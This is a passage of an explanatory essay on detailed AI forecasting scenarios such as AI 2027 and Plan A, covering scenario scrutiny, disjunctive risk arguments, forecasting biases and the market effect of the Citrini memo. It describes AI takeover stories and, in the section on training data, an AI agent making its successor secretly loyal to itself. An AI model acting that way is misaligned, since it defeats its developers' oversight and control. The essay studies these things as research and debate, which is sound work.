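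In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged anyone who counted his story's mistakes against his judgment to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. The comparison is fair in that both authors run the same risk of being wrong, but it leaves out critics who wrote nothing because they thought nobody could forecast in such detail. It is also easy to win when few people compete. The prizes for alternatives to AI 2027 attracted only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them poor.

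A plain forecast is easier to check than a story because it gives a probability and doesn't require the reader to accept anything else. Stories are better for showing two people where they disagree.

Detailed scenarios also reach people who would never read a table of probabilities. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance. A large readership isn't evidence that the story is accurate, and vivid detail can make readers think a story is more likely than it is.

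### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gives a further reason for detail, which applies more to plans than to predictions. If nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, the policy is probably bad. To test a policy, whoever proposes it puts it into a concrete story and keeps asking "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If someone in the story is ignoring an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why.

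Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. A call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI sounds good, but the person making it may not have thought about what it would look like in practice. The group calls such phrases applause lights, but adds that some people who use them do have a plan, and a story gives them a chance to spell it out.

Other proposals fail one step later. Past waves of automation created new jobs, so a government might plan to retrain workers. In the story, AI then takes over all office work, and the displaced workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer has to say whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will solve robotics so that robots can take the manual ones too. The plan assumed that AI would be like earlier technologies, which could do the old jobs but not the new ones.

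The goal "Beat China" is similarly incomplete unless its supporters can say what winning the race is for. The group quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, license the technology to Beijing, lobby for a ban on rival systems, or do nothing and enjoy rapid growth until China catches up.

Plans also tend to rest on hopeful assumptions about other people. Two countries that were racing before they signed a treaty will probably look for ways to break it. The group suggests asking "what if" questions about the finished story, such as what happens if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to make its own advanced chips.

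The group's most instructive example is its own attempt to write a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. The team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly. The discovery also changed what the team thought governments should be doing now.

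Plan A has since filled that gap with claims that engineers can check. Alexander wrote for Astral Codex Ten that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Critics can refute the plan by showing that these estimates are badly wrong.

A story can also show that a policy misses the main problem. The group adds a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm they cause to the 2027 of its own scenario. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold without knowing whether the system is aligned, and its Chinese competitor is two months behind. The law hardly affects OpenBrain's choice between continuing, which may mean losing control of its AI, and stopping, which means giving up its lead.

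A supporter of the law could answer that it is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or that it is only one part of a larger package. The group accepts both answers. For a modest policy, the group suggests finding a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far it departs from the future the writer expected. These questions are useful, but the answers depend on the writer's expectations. Liability fails in AI 2027 partly because the authors had already decided that the race would be close and the AI misaligned.

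The equilibrium test also has a weakness, since it leaves a lot of room for judgment. One commenter on the essay thought it failed for leaders such as Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls did not seem to follow any national interest. The group had already conceded in a footnote that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, and asked only that the writer give the reason. But a writer can explain almost any odd decision by the character of the person who makes it.

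### Necessary but not sufficient

The AI Futures Project treats scenario scrutiny as a minimum requirement for AI plans. It compares a plan to a bid for a construction contract. The firm has to submit a blueprint, a cost breakdown and calculations showing that the building will stand, but submitting them does not entitle it to the contract. Likewise, a plausible story in which a policy works is not enough to make the policy good.

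A good ending in one story is weak support for a policy, because the policy may do badly in all the other plausible stories and because a writer can often get a good ending by assuming enough. Plan A assumes good decisions in Washington, and its writers put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and one story isn't enough to make that comparison.

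It is less clear that passing the test is necessary. A writer may fail to find a good story because she knows too little about diplomacy or chips, and some policies work for reasons nobody foresaw. So failure should count for more when several people with different knowledge have tried.

On the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo extended the demand to people who have no plan and expect society to muddle through. He asked what that would look like, and suggested it might resemble AI 2027, which "doesn't end very well". The question is fair, but AI 2027 is only one story about muddling through, and someone more hopeful could write another.

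The group acknowledges four drawbacks. First, people get hung up on specifics, because a story doesn't show which parts the writer is sure of or which parts the argument needs. As the group points out, it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Second, stories take longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official needs the list as well. Third, writers may grow more confident because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about whatever they skipped. Fourth, they may become too attached to one scenario, which the group thinks is perhaps the biggest risk.

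Plan A provides evidence of the third drawback. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that the story also seems to assume politicians will see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and that it does not consider a government takeover of the AI companies. The team had spent most of a year on the scenario by then. Still, Kokotajlo and the reader would have had a harder time finding these gaps in a two-page summary.

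According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the Windows on Theory blog, some measures that help in one bad scenario could make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power. Someone who had read only a story about terrorists, and become attached to it, could easily miss this.

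The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points, which takes a lot of work. AI 2027 took about five people more than half a year, by Kokotajlo's estimate. Plan A includes shorter stories about rival policies, including a complete shutdown of AI development, but one of its writers said in the comments that these were less detailed and ended without a definite outcome. The policy the authors prefer has therefore had much more scrutiny than its competitors, which makes the comparison harder to trust.

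### Many paths to one ending

Some authors agree that their particular story is unlikely, but argue that most other stories would end in the same way.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the Sable story because it was plausible and easy to write. They are unsure when such events would begin, but they started the story as soon as possible because a later start would have meant inventing more technology. They describe it as one arbitrary route among many, and call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be full of odd details that would make a story hard to believe. Someone describing the present day to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to the radio, would have had to explain a great deal before reaching social media.

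Yudkowsky and Soares sketch other ways the story could start. A breakthrough in memory or learning might produce AIs that are much more general than today's. Progress might stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and people would keep patching small problems until the AIs could take over if they worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same ending in each case. In their terms, an outcome is an "easy call" if almost all pathways lead to it.

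A disaster can be likely even if each detailed story of how it happens is unlikely. Suppose there are ten possible paths to a disaster, each with a 6% chance. Any one of the ten stories is 94% likely to be wrong, but because only one path can happen, their chances add up, and the disaster is 60% likely.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model, though real risks usually mix them. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

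Kaj Sotala, who studies AI risk, applied the disjunctive idea in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018). Sotala wrote that most discussion had centred on one story, in which a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The full chapter covers alternatives at several points, including how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain autonomy, and when it might turn against humanity.

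A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much alternatives matter. Suppose a disaster needs three things to happen, and each can come about in three independent ways, each with a 50% chance. A story that follows one way at each stage has a 12.5% chance (0.5³). But each stage has an 87.5% chance of happening in at least one way, so the chance that all three happen is 67%. Adding a fourth requirement that can be met in only one way, with a 30% chance, lowers the total to 20%. Alternatives help only at the stages that have them, so critics of a disjunctive argument will do best to look for a stage that has none.

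MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a disjunctive argument for one such stage without telling a story. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans because it would have many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough. Soares makes a broader claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and avoiding them means steering a narrow course.

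Counting stories cannot establish this, because one path to safety might be likelier than ten paths to disaster combined. Each path needs a probability that accounts for how it ends. A path that is 12% likely and leads to disaster half the time adds 6 percentage points to the chance of disaster. These probabilities can be added only if the paths don't overlap. If ten such paths were independent, several could happen at once, and the chance of disaster would be 46%, not 60%.

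The paths may also share a premise. If all ten stories assume that developers cannot give an AI the goals they intend, and each 6% figure takes this for granted, then a reader who gives the premise a 50% chance should halve the total from 60% to 30%. Adding ten more stories with the same premise would not make that premise more likely. Someone who wants to show that the paths converge therefore needs an argument for the shared premise that holds whether AI arrives by a sudden breakthrough or by slow accumulation.

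Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the details of the Sable story. Those arguments include the claims that AI is very hard to align and that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to win, partly because it would find routes at least as good as any that humans can think of. The story illustrates these claims well enough if they are right. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a hundred similar stories would be more convincing, but even that many would not justify the conclusion if the claims were wrong.

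They invite unpersuaded readers to write their own equally detailed story. In their experience, optimistic stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Plan A is a useful test of this because it assumes neither. Its AIs become trustworthy only after about a decade of work under tight controls. But the story needs a run of good decisions that its authors consider unlikely, which fits Soares's picture of a narrow course fairly well.

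Kokotajlo told Sun that he would most like to see scenarios with at least a tenth of AI 2027's detail from people inside AI companies who expect things to go fine. He had just been disappointed by a post from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which gave dates for the next few years but not nearly enough detail on how the AI would be made safe or who would control it. Kokotajlo's explanation for why people at these companies write so few scenarios of any kind is that they are too busy building AI, though the shortage of detailed hopeful ones might also mean that good outcomes are hard to reach.

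## What does a detailed scenario do to readers and to events?

Scenario writers learn by working a story out, but readers get only the finished version. From it, readers can learn of a danger they had missed, but they can also come to think the ending is likelier than the evidence warrants. If enough readers act on the scenario, they may change the events it describes.

### Why a fuller story seems likelier

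The best-known experiment on this subject is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken and very bright woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The students had apparently chosen the description that better matched what they had been told about Linda.

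The error was hard to remove. When people were asked which description they would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. So did 36% of a group of social science graduate students, all of whom had taken several statistics courses. When practising physicians ranked lists of symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, they made the same error in 91% of cases, placing a typical and an untypical symptom together above the untypical symptom alone.

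Adding a cause to an event makes it seem more likely, just as adding a fitting trait does, which is why the research matters for scenarios. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

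That July the two psychologists put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The gap was smaller for a 30% drop in American oil consumption, which the forecasters put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

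Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break, they drift towards the easier question of how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for both events together, even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

Different forecasters answered the two versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read only about the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, which was under martial law at the time, while the other group's version mentioned it. The two averages cannot both be right, but the error could be in the lower one. A story may raise a reader's estimate by supplying something the reader had missed. This is a fair defence of AI scenarios, since a person who cannot picture how an AI would gain power may put the chance too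 low. But it does not show that a scenario raises the estimate by the right amount.

Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a broader explanation in "The Simulation Heuristic" (1982). People often judge how likely an event is with a mental shortcut, or heuristic. They try to imagine how the event would come about, and if that is easy, they call it likely. In one of the essay's examples, two men reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. The first man's flight left on time, but the second man's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone thinks the second man will be more upset. Both men expected to miss their flights and both did, but it is easier to imagine the second man catching his.

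Readers of a scenario don't have to do this imagining themselves. In another of the 1983 tests, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. In this and similar problems, adding a motive raised the estimates if it was plausible but did not immediately come to mind. Good scenario writers look for such motives. In AI 2027, for example, China's theft gives OpenBrain a reason to press on.

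The shortcut can also make people too hopeful. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to see an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A reader of AI 2040: Plan A sees each step of the agreement lead to the next, but has to imagine for themselves the dozens of ways it might collapse. The same bias would lead people to underrate a disaster that could happen in ten ways, each with a 6% chance.

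Some psychologists think the laboratory results exaggerate the problem. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when the questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found evidence of this themselves. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Readers of an AI scenario can try something similar by imagining a hundred futures in which AI research speeds up sharply and asking in how many of them a theft like China's would happen first.

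### Working through many scenarios

Reading several stories might seem a good way to avoid being swayed too much by one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years, reported a test of something close to this idea in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. One might expect foxes to benefit most from considering more possibilities.

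Detailed scenarios misled the foxes most. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many smaller ones that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities now added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

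In an invented example, an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of holding together and a 20% chance of breaking up. Following Tetlock's method, she then considers six detailed ways it could break up. She gives each a 13% chance, 78% in all, and sees no reason to lower her 80% for survival, so her probabilities add up to 158%. If she divides them all by 1.58 to bring the total back to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 49%, more than double her first estimate, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

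Tetlock's experts made a correction of this kind, but the foxes' adjusted forecasts were still no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2006) that the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the subject, while hedgehogs were protected by their habit of scoffing at odd hypotheticals. The exercise also led the experts to assign higher probabilities to events that did not happen. Tetlock's explanation was that as the images grow more vivid, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

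The experiment covered only Canada's possible disintegration and the Japanese economy. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that made dramatic change seem more likely was bound to make forecasts about Canada less accurate. The same exercise might have improved forecasts made in 1988 about the Soviet Union. But most of the futures a scenario writer can invent will not happen, so a method that makes all of them seem more likely will usually reduce accuracy if people use it to set probabilities.

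Training can apparently reduce the harm. Tetlock later helped to run a four-year forecasting tournament, which Collins describes in *Better forecasting*. Some participants learned to reason about probabilities and others to develop scenarios, with less than an hour of training a year. Collins calls the programme a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. The scenario course encouraged forecasters to imagine more possible futures, but it also warned them against expecting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

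Scenario planning has more support as an aid to decisions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, one of the method's leading academic advocates, reported that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts of things like profit margins and market share after using scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Three years later, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group when forecasting social trends over five decades, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students were forecasting things they knew more about.

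Scenarios may also make people less sensitive to how a choice is worded. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. The students' own ratings of decision quality also improved more with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools.

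The best evidence from people at work comes from three workshops that Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran for American transport agencies, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). The agencies had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years, and they invited company executives, government planners and other specialists to advise them. Each expert judged the proposed investments three times: at the start, after a morning working on one scenario with a group, and after hearing how the other groups had fared with different scenarios.

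In the first two workshops, most judgments changed by the end, but overall confidence did not. At the ocean port, where the researchers used the finer scale, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. The port experts' judgments tended to move in the direction their scenario favoured. Among the judgments that shifted after the single scenario, 47% became more favourable to the investment. The figure was 63% for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful.

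If AI scenarios work in the same way, an official who has read only AI 2027 will probably become more supportive of policies that would help in that world, such as protecting AI models from theft, and less supportive of ones that would not, such as liability laws. The port experts changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain of beforehand, against 71% of all judgments, so the effect should be strongest on people who have not yet made up their minds.

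Hearing about several scenarios had a more useful effect in the third workshop, where 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and more flexible options, such as setting aside money for a type of infrastructure. The share of their recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, and support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. Sets like the British government's five AI futures could plausibly have the same benefit, since their users can look for policies that do tolerably well in all five.

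The Phadnis study has no control group, because the agencies needed advice from everyone they had invited. Some judgments would have changed anyway, since people rarely give identical answers to the same questionnaire twice. The 351 recommendations in the last workshop came from only 27 people, who had read on the form which options were more flexible and may have guessed what the exercise was for. None of these experiments used a scenario about advanced AI, so applying their results to readers of AI 2027 means extrapolating from experiments about freight, Canada and diplomatic crises.

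Together, the studies suggest that scenarios are better for comparing actions than for estimating how likely events are. For example, a person can learn from a scenario that an investment would be wasted if oil prices doubled, without knowing whether prices will double.

### How 2027 became a prediction

Detail can also mislead readers about what the author believes. AI 2027 has a year in its title and a date on every chapter, and many people concluded that its authors had predicted AGI in 2027. They only considered 2027 the single most likely year. When the scenario appeared, its lead author's median was 2028, meaning he thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

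The authors had said so in a footnote. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they also put a note in the scenario itself, adding that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built.

The misreading continued in January 2026, when newspapers reporting that Kokotajlo had postponed the possible destruction of humanity still counted the delay from 2027. Counting from 2027 would make the shift in Lifland's median look about twice as long as it was.

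The error also affects how people will judge the scenario later. If AGI arrives in 2029, someone who thinks the authors promised it for 2027 will call them wrong, while someone who knows their medians won't be surprised. A footnote probably couldn't have prevented this, because readers remember the year in the title and repeat it to people who never see the document, and a probability distribution can't be repeated as briefly. Printing the authors' medians next to the chapter dates might have helped, because journalists would at least have had the right number to copy.

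### Forecasts that change the future

Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can change what they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named one version of this the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads depositors to withdraw their money at once. A forecast can also be self-defeating. If the radio predicts terrible traffic on Friday evening and enough drivers stay at home, the roads will be clear.

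The problem can be written as a simple equation. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster announces and *f*(*p*) the real probability once people have reacted to the announcement. The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose that a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody warns of it, and that every ten points of announced probability lead people to take precautions that cut the chance by five points:

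*f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if no one reacts to a forecast, and announcing a probability lowers that chance by half the announced figure. A forecaster who announces 60% lowers the chance to 30% and looks like an alarmist. Announcing 40% would be accurate, because the reaction lowers the chance to 40%. But a forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being right has a reason to announce 100%, which would lower the chance to 10%, at least until people learned to discount such announcements.

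Merton's bank example raises a different problem for forecasters, because two opposite forecasts can both be accurate. The bank survives or fails depending on which outcome everyone expects, so a forecaster needs more than accuracy to choose which forecast to publish.

### A memo from June 2028

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and its collaborator Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional market report dated June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace office workers from early 2026. Profits rise at first, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, approaches 8,000 in October 2026. Then people without jobs stop spending, loans to software companies go bad, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the index falls 38% from its peak. They described the report in its introduction as "a scenario, not a prediction".

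Citrini Research's memo came out on a Sunday. On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

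The scenario was only part of the explanation. President Trump had just announced new global tariffs to replace ones that had been struck down. Anthropic also said on Monday that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mostly on IBM computers, and IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their worst day since 2000. Insider.gr's *Το τρίπτυχο που πυροδότησε scare trade σε μετοχές εταιρειών*, a Greek market report, lists a third AI-related trigger, a warning from the author Nassim Taleb that software companies might go bankrupt.

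The falls in individual shares are better evidence of the memo's influence. In the story, AI agents shop around for users and avoid card fees, which hurts food delivery apps and payment companies. DoorDash and American Express both fell at least 6% that Monday, and Visa and Mastercard dropped too. COBOL and tariffs do not explain DoorDash's fall very well. Separating the causes properly would require comparing the companies in the memo with similar ones that Citrini left out.

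Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors need not have mistaken it for a prediction. If an investor took the 38% at face value as the loss in such a crisis and changed no other assumption, raising the probability of the crisis by 2.6 percentage points would justify paying about 1% less for the index (0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%). Investors might have made that adjustment because the memo drew their attention to a real risk or because its vivid story was easy to imagine, and the price movement would look the same in both cases. Tetlock's experts changed their estimates by far more than three points because a story was easy to imagine.

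The evidence is too weak to call the memo self-fulfilling. The crisis in its story comes from layoffs and weak consumer spending, and one bad day on the stock market hardly affects either. The memo could have a more direct effect through credit, because lenders who expect software companies to default may charge them higher interest, which makes default more likely. Shares in KKR and Blackstone, two investment firms, fell at least 6% as investors worried about loans to software companies, but a fall in the lenders' own shares is only weak evidence that they will lend less.

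The memo could also turn out to be slightly self-defeating. Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, responded that shopping by AI agents would transform the industry, which would have to adapt. If delivery companies adapt in time, the damage in the story becomes less likely. Within four days, the trading firm Citadel Securities had also published a rebuttal arguing that the memo's authors did not understand basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

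### Does a story about a race encourage racing?

Some readers of AI 2027, such as Vice President JD Vance, can influence the events it describes. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

Some critics complain that stories in which the United States and China race to superintelligence will persuade both countries that they are in a race. By this argument, a scenario meant to warn about rivalry could help create it. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it might encourage countries to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder.

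Kokotajlo and colleagues intended the opposite lesson, since racing kills nearly everyone in one of their two endings. But a reader who believes that superintelligence is close and doubts that it will be hard to control will read AI 2027 as an argument for building it before China does. The hopeful ending leaves room for this reading, because the United States stays ahead in it.

Vance's answer shows that a reader of AI 2027 can come away worried about losing the race, but it doesn't show that the scenario caused the worry. American politicians were talking about an AI race with China long before April 2025, which is one reason AI 2027 includes a race. If governments are racing, a scenario that leaves out the race to avoid encouraging it would be less accurate. A better answer to the complaint is to show a believable way out of the race, as Plan A attempts to do.

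### Stories that AI systems learn from

Scenarios about AI can become training data for AI systems. Companies train language models on huge collections of internet text, including stories in which AI systems deceive their makers. A model could learn from such stories how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). One version learned from ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus computer-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one version's documents, AI systems misbehaved in difficult situations, and in the other's they behaved well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science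 fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including AI 2027. In the scenario, Agent-4 wonders how to make its successor loyal to itself. In the corresponding question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

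| Training text | Harmful answers, questions based on articles | Harmful answers, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. So the bad examples had a small effect, limited to situations like the ones they described, while the good examples also helped in new situations.

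After this stage, developers train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues added this training, the model trained on the bad examples gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that the earlier exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Other ways of adding such documents did cause a lasting increase in harmful answers. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained on good examples gave harmful answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

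The results give scenario writers little reason to feel guilty. The researchers added more than 100,000 times as much text as a 50,000-token scenario, which would be about one ten-millionth of the training text, though commentary on a famous scenario multiplies its presence online. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between two written answers, which is different from acting on them. If the effect carries over to larger models, writing more stories about trustworthy AI looks more promising than withholding warnings, because adding good examples reduced harmful answers much more than removing nearly everything about AI did.

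### Warnings that work

If governments read AI 2027, slow the race and avoid the disaster, as its authors hope, the events in its later chapters will not happen. It would be odd to count this against the authors.

A warning is a conditional forecast. Suppose a doctor tells a smoker that he will probably have a heart attack within ten years unless he quits. If he quits and stays healthy, the doctor was not mistaken, because the warning was about what would happen if he kept smoking. His good health does not prove the doctor right either, since he might have been fine anyway. The evidence for the warning comes from comparing other smokers who quit with those who did not. Nobody has a comparable group of worlds in which to check a warning about superintelligence.

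This gives forecasters a convenient excuse, since anyone whose disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning worked. The excuse is credible only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand and there is evidence that the warning led particular people to change course by enough to matter. A treaty whose negotiators cited AI 2027 would be reasonable evidence. The authors have since moved their forecasts to later dates, but this isn't good evidence that the warning worked, because they attribute most of the change to flaws in their old model, which would have been there even if nobody had read the scenario.

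## Why do some authors set out a baseline future as a floor for comparison?

Nobody can observe the world both with and without an AI policy, so the next best option is to describe the future that would follow without the policy and compare the policy with that. Authors sometimes call this baseline a floor.

"Floor" has three meanings in this field. It may be a baseline, the future to expect if nobody takes a proposed action. It may be a benchmark plan, worked out in detail so that its authors can ask supporters of rival plans to do better. Or it may be a lower-bound scenario, built on deliberately modest assumptions so that its author can argue that the real outcome would be at least as extreme.

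Events can turn out much worse than the baseline, which is only a best guess. They can also turn out worse than the benchmark plan, even if a government adopts it.

### The world without the plan

The standard definition of a baseline comes from cost-benefit analysis. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to measure a rule against "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". The Biden administration issued a new version in November 2023, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*. OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) discussed the baseline before the need for regulation. That order makes sense, because an agency can't tell whether it has a problem to solve until it has worked out what would happen if it did nothing.

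The value of a plan is therefore the difference between the future with it and the future without it. Suppose a town is considering a £40 million flood barrier that would prevent 70% of flood damage. Engineers may also be about to build a dam upstream, which would halve the damage with or without the barrier. All the figures are invented and cover the next 30 years.

| Baseline | Damage without the barrier | Damage with the barrier | Damage prevented | Net benefit after paying £40m |
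|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dam | £100m | £30m | £70m | £30m |
| Dam | £50m | £15m | £35m | −£5m |

The barrier works equally well in both rows, but it is worth building only if there is no dam. A planner who didn't know about the dam would wrongly recommend building the barrier, even with every fact about the barrier itself correct.

The present is a poor substitute for a baseline. Suppose floods did £20 million of damage to a town over the past 30 years, and the climate is getting wetter. Over the next 30 years, floods would do £100 million of damage if the town built nothing, and £30 million if it built a barrier but no dam. A before-and-after comparison would make the barrier look harmful, although it would have prevented £70 million of damage.

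A baseline also has to include what everyone else will do. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies to account for other recent or proposed rules and the likely responses to them. For AI, this means including the safety work that companies would do anyway. A law that requires companies to test their models achieves little if they would all have done so without it.

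The centre suggests using several baselines when the baseline is uncertain, and comparing every option with each. The town would then get two answers, and would know to find out about the dam before debating the barrier.

### Hanson's world of copied workers

*The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson's conditional scenario about emulated brains, is a thorough attempt to describe a baseline before recommending anything. Hanson makes one large assumption, that sometime in the next century or so, before anyone works out how to build human-level AI in another way, engineers will learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it cheaply on a computer. The simulation, called an "em", thinks and talks as the original person would.

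Hanson then applies standard economics and social science to these new workers. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. With an unlimited supply of workers, wages fall to the cost of renting the hardware for one em. Companies copy only the best people in each field, so most of the trillions of ems are copied from a small number of exceptional humans. Labour no longer limits growth, and the economy, which today doubles about every 15 years, doubles every month or faster.

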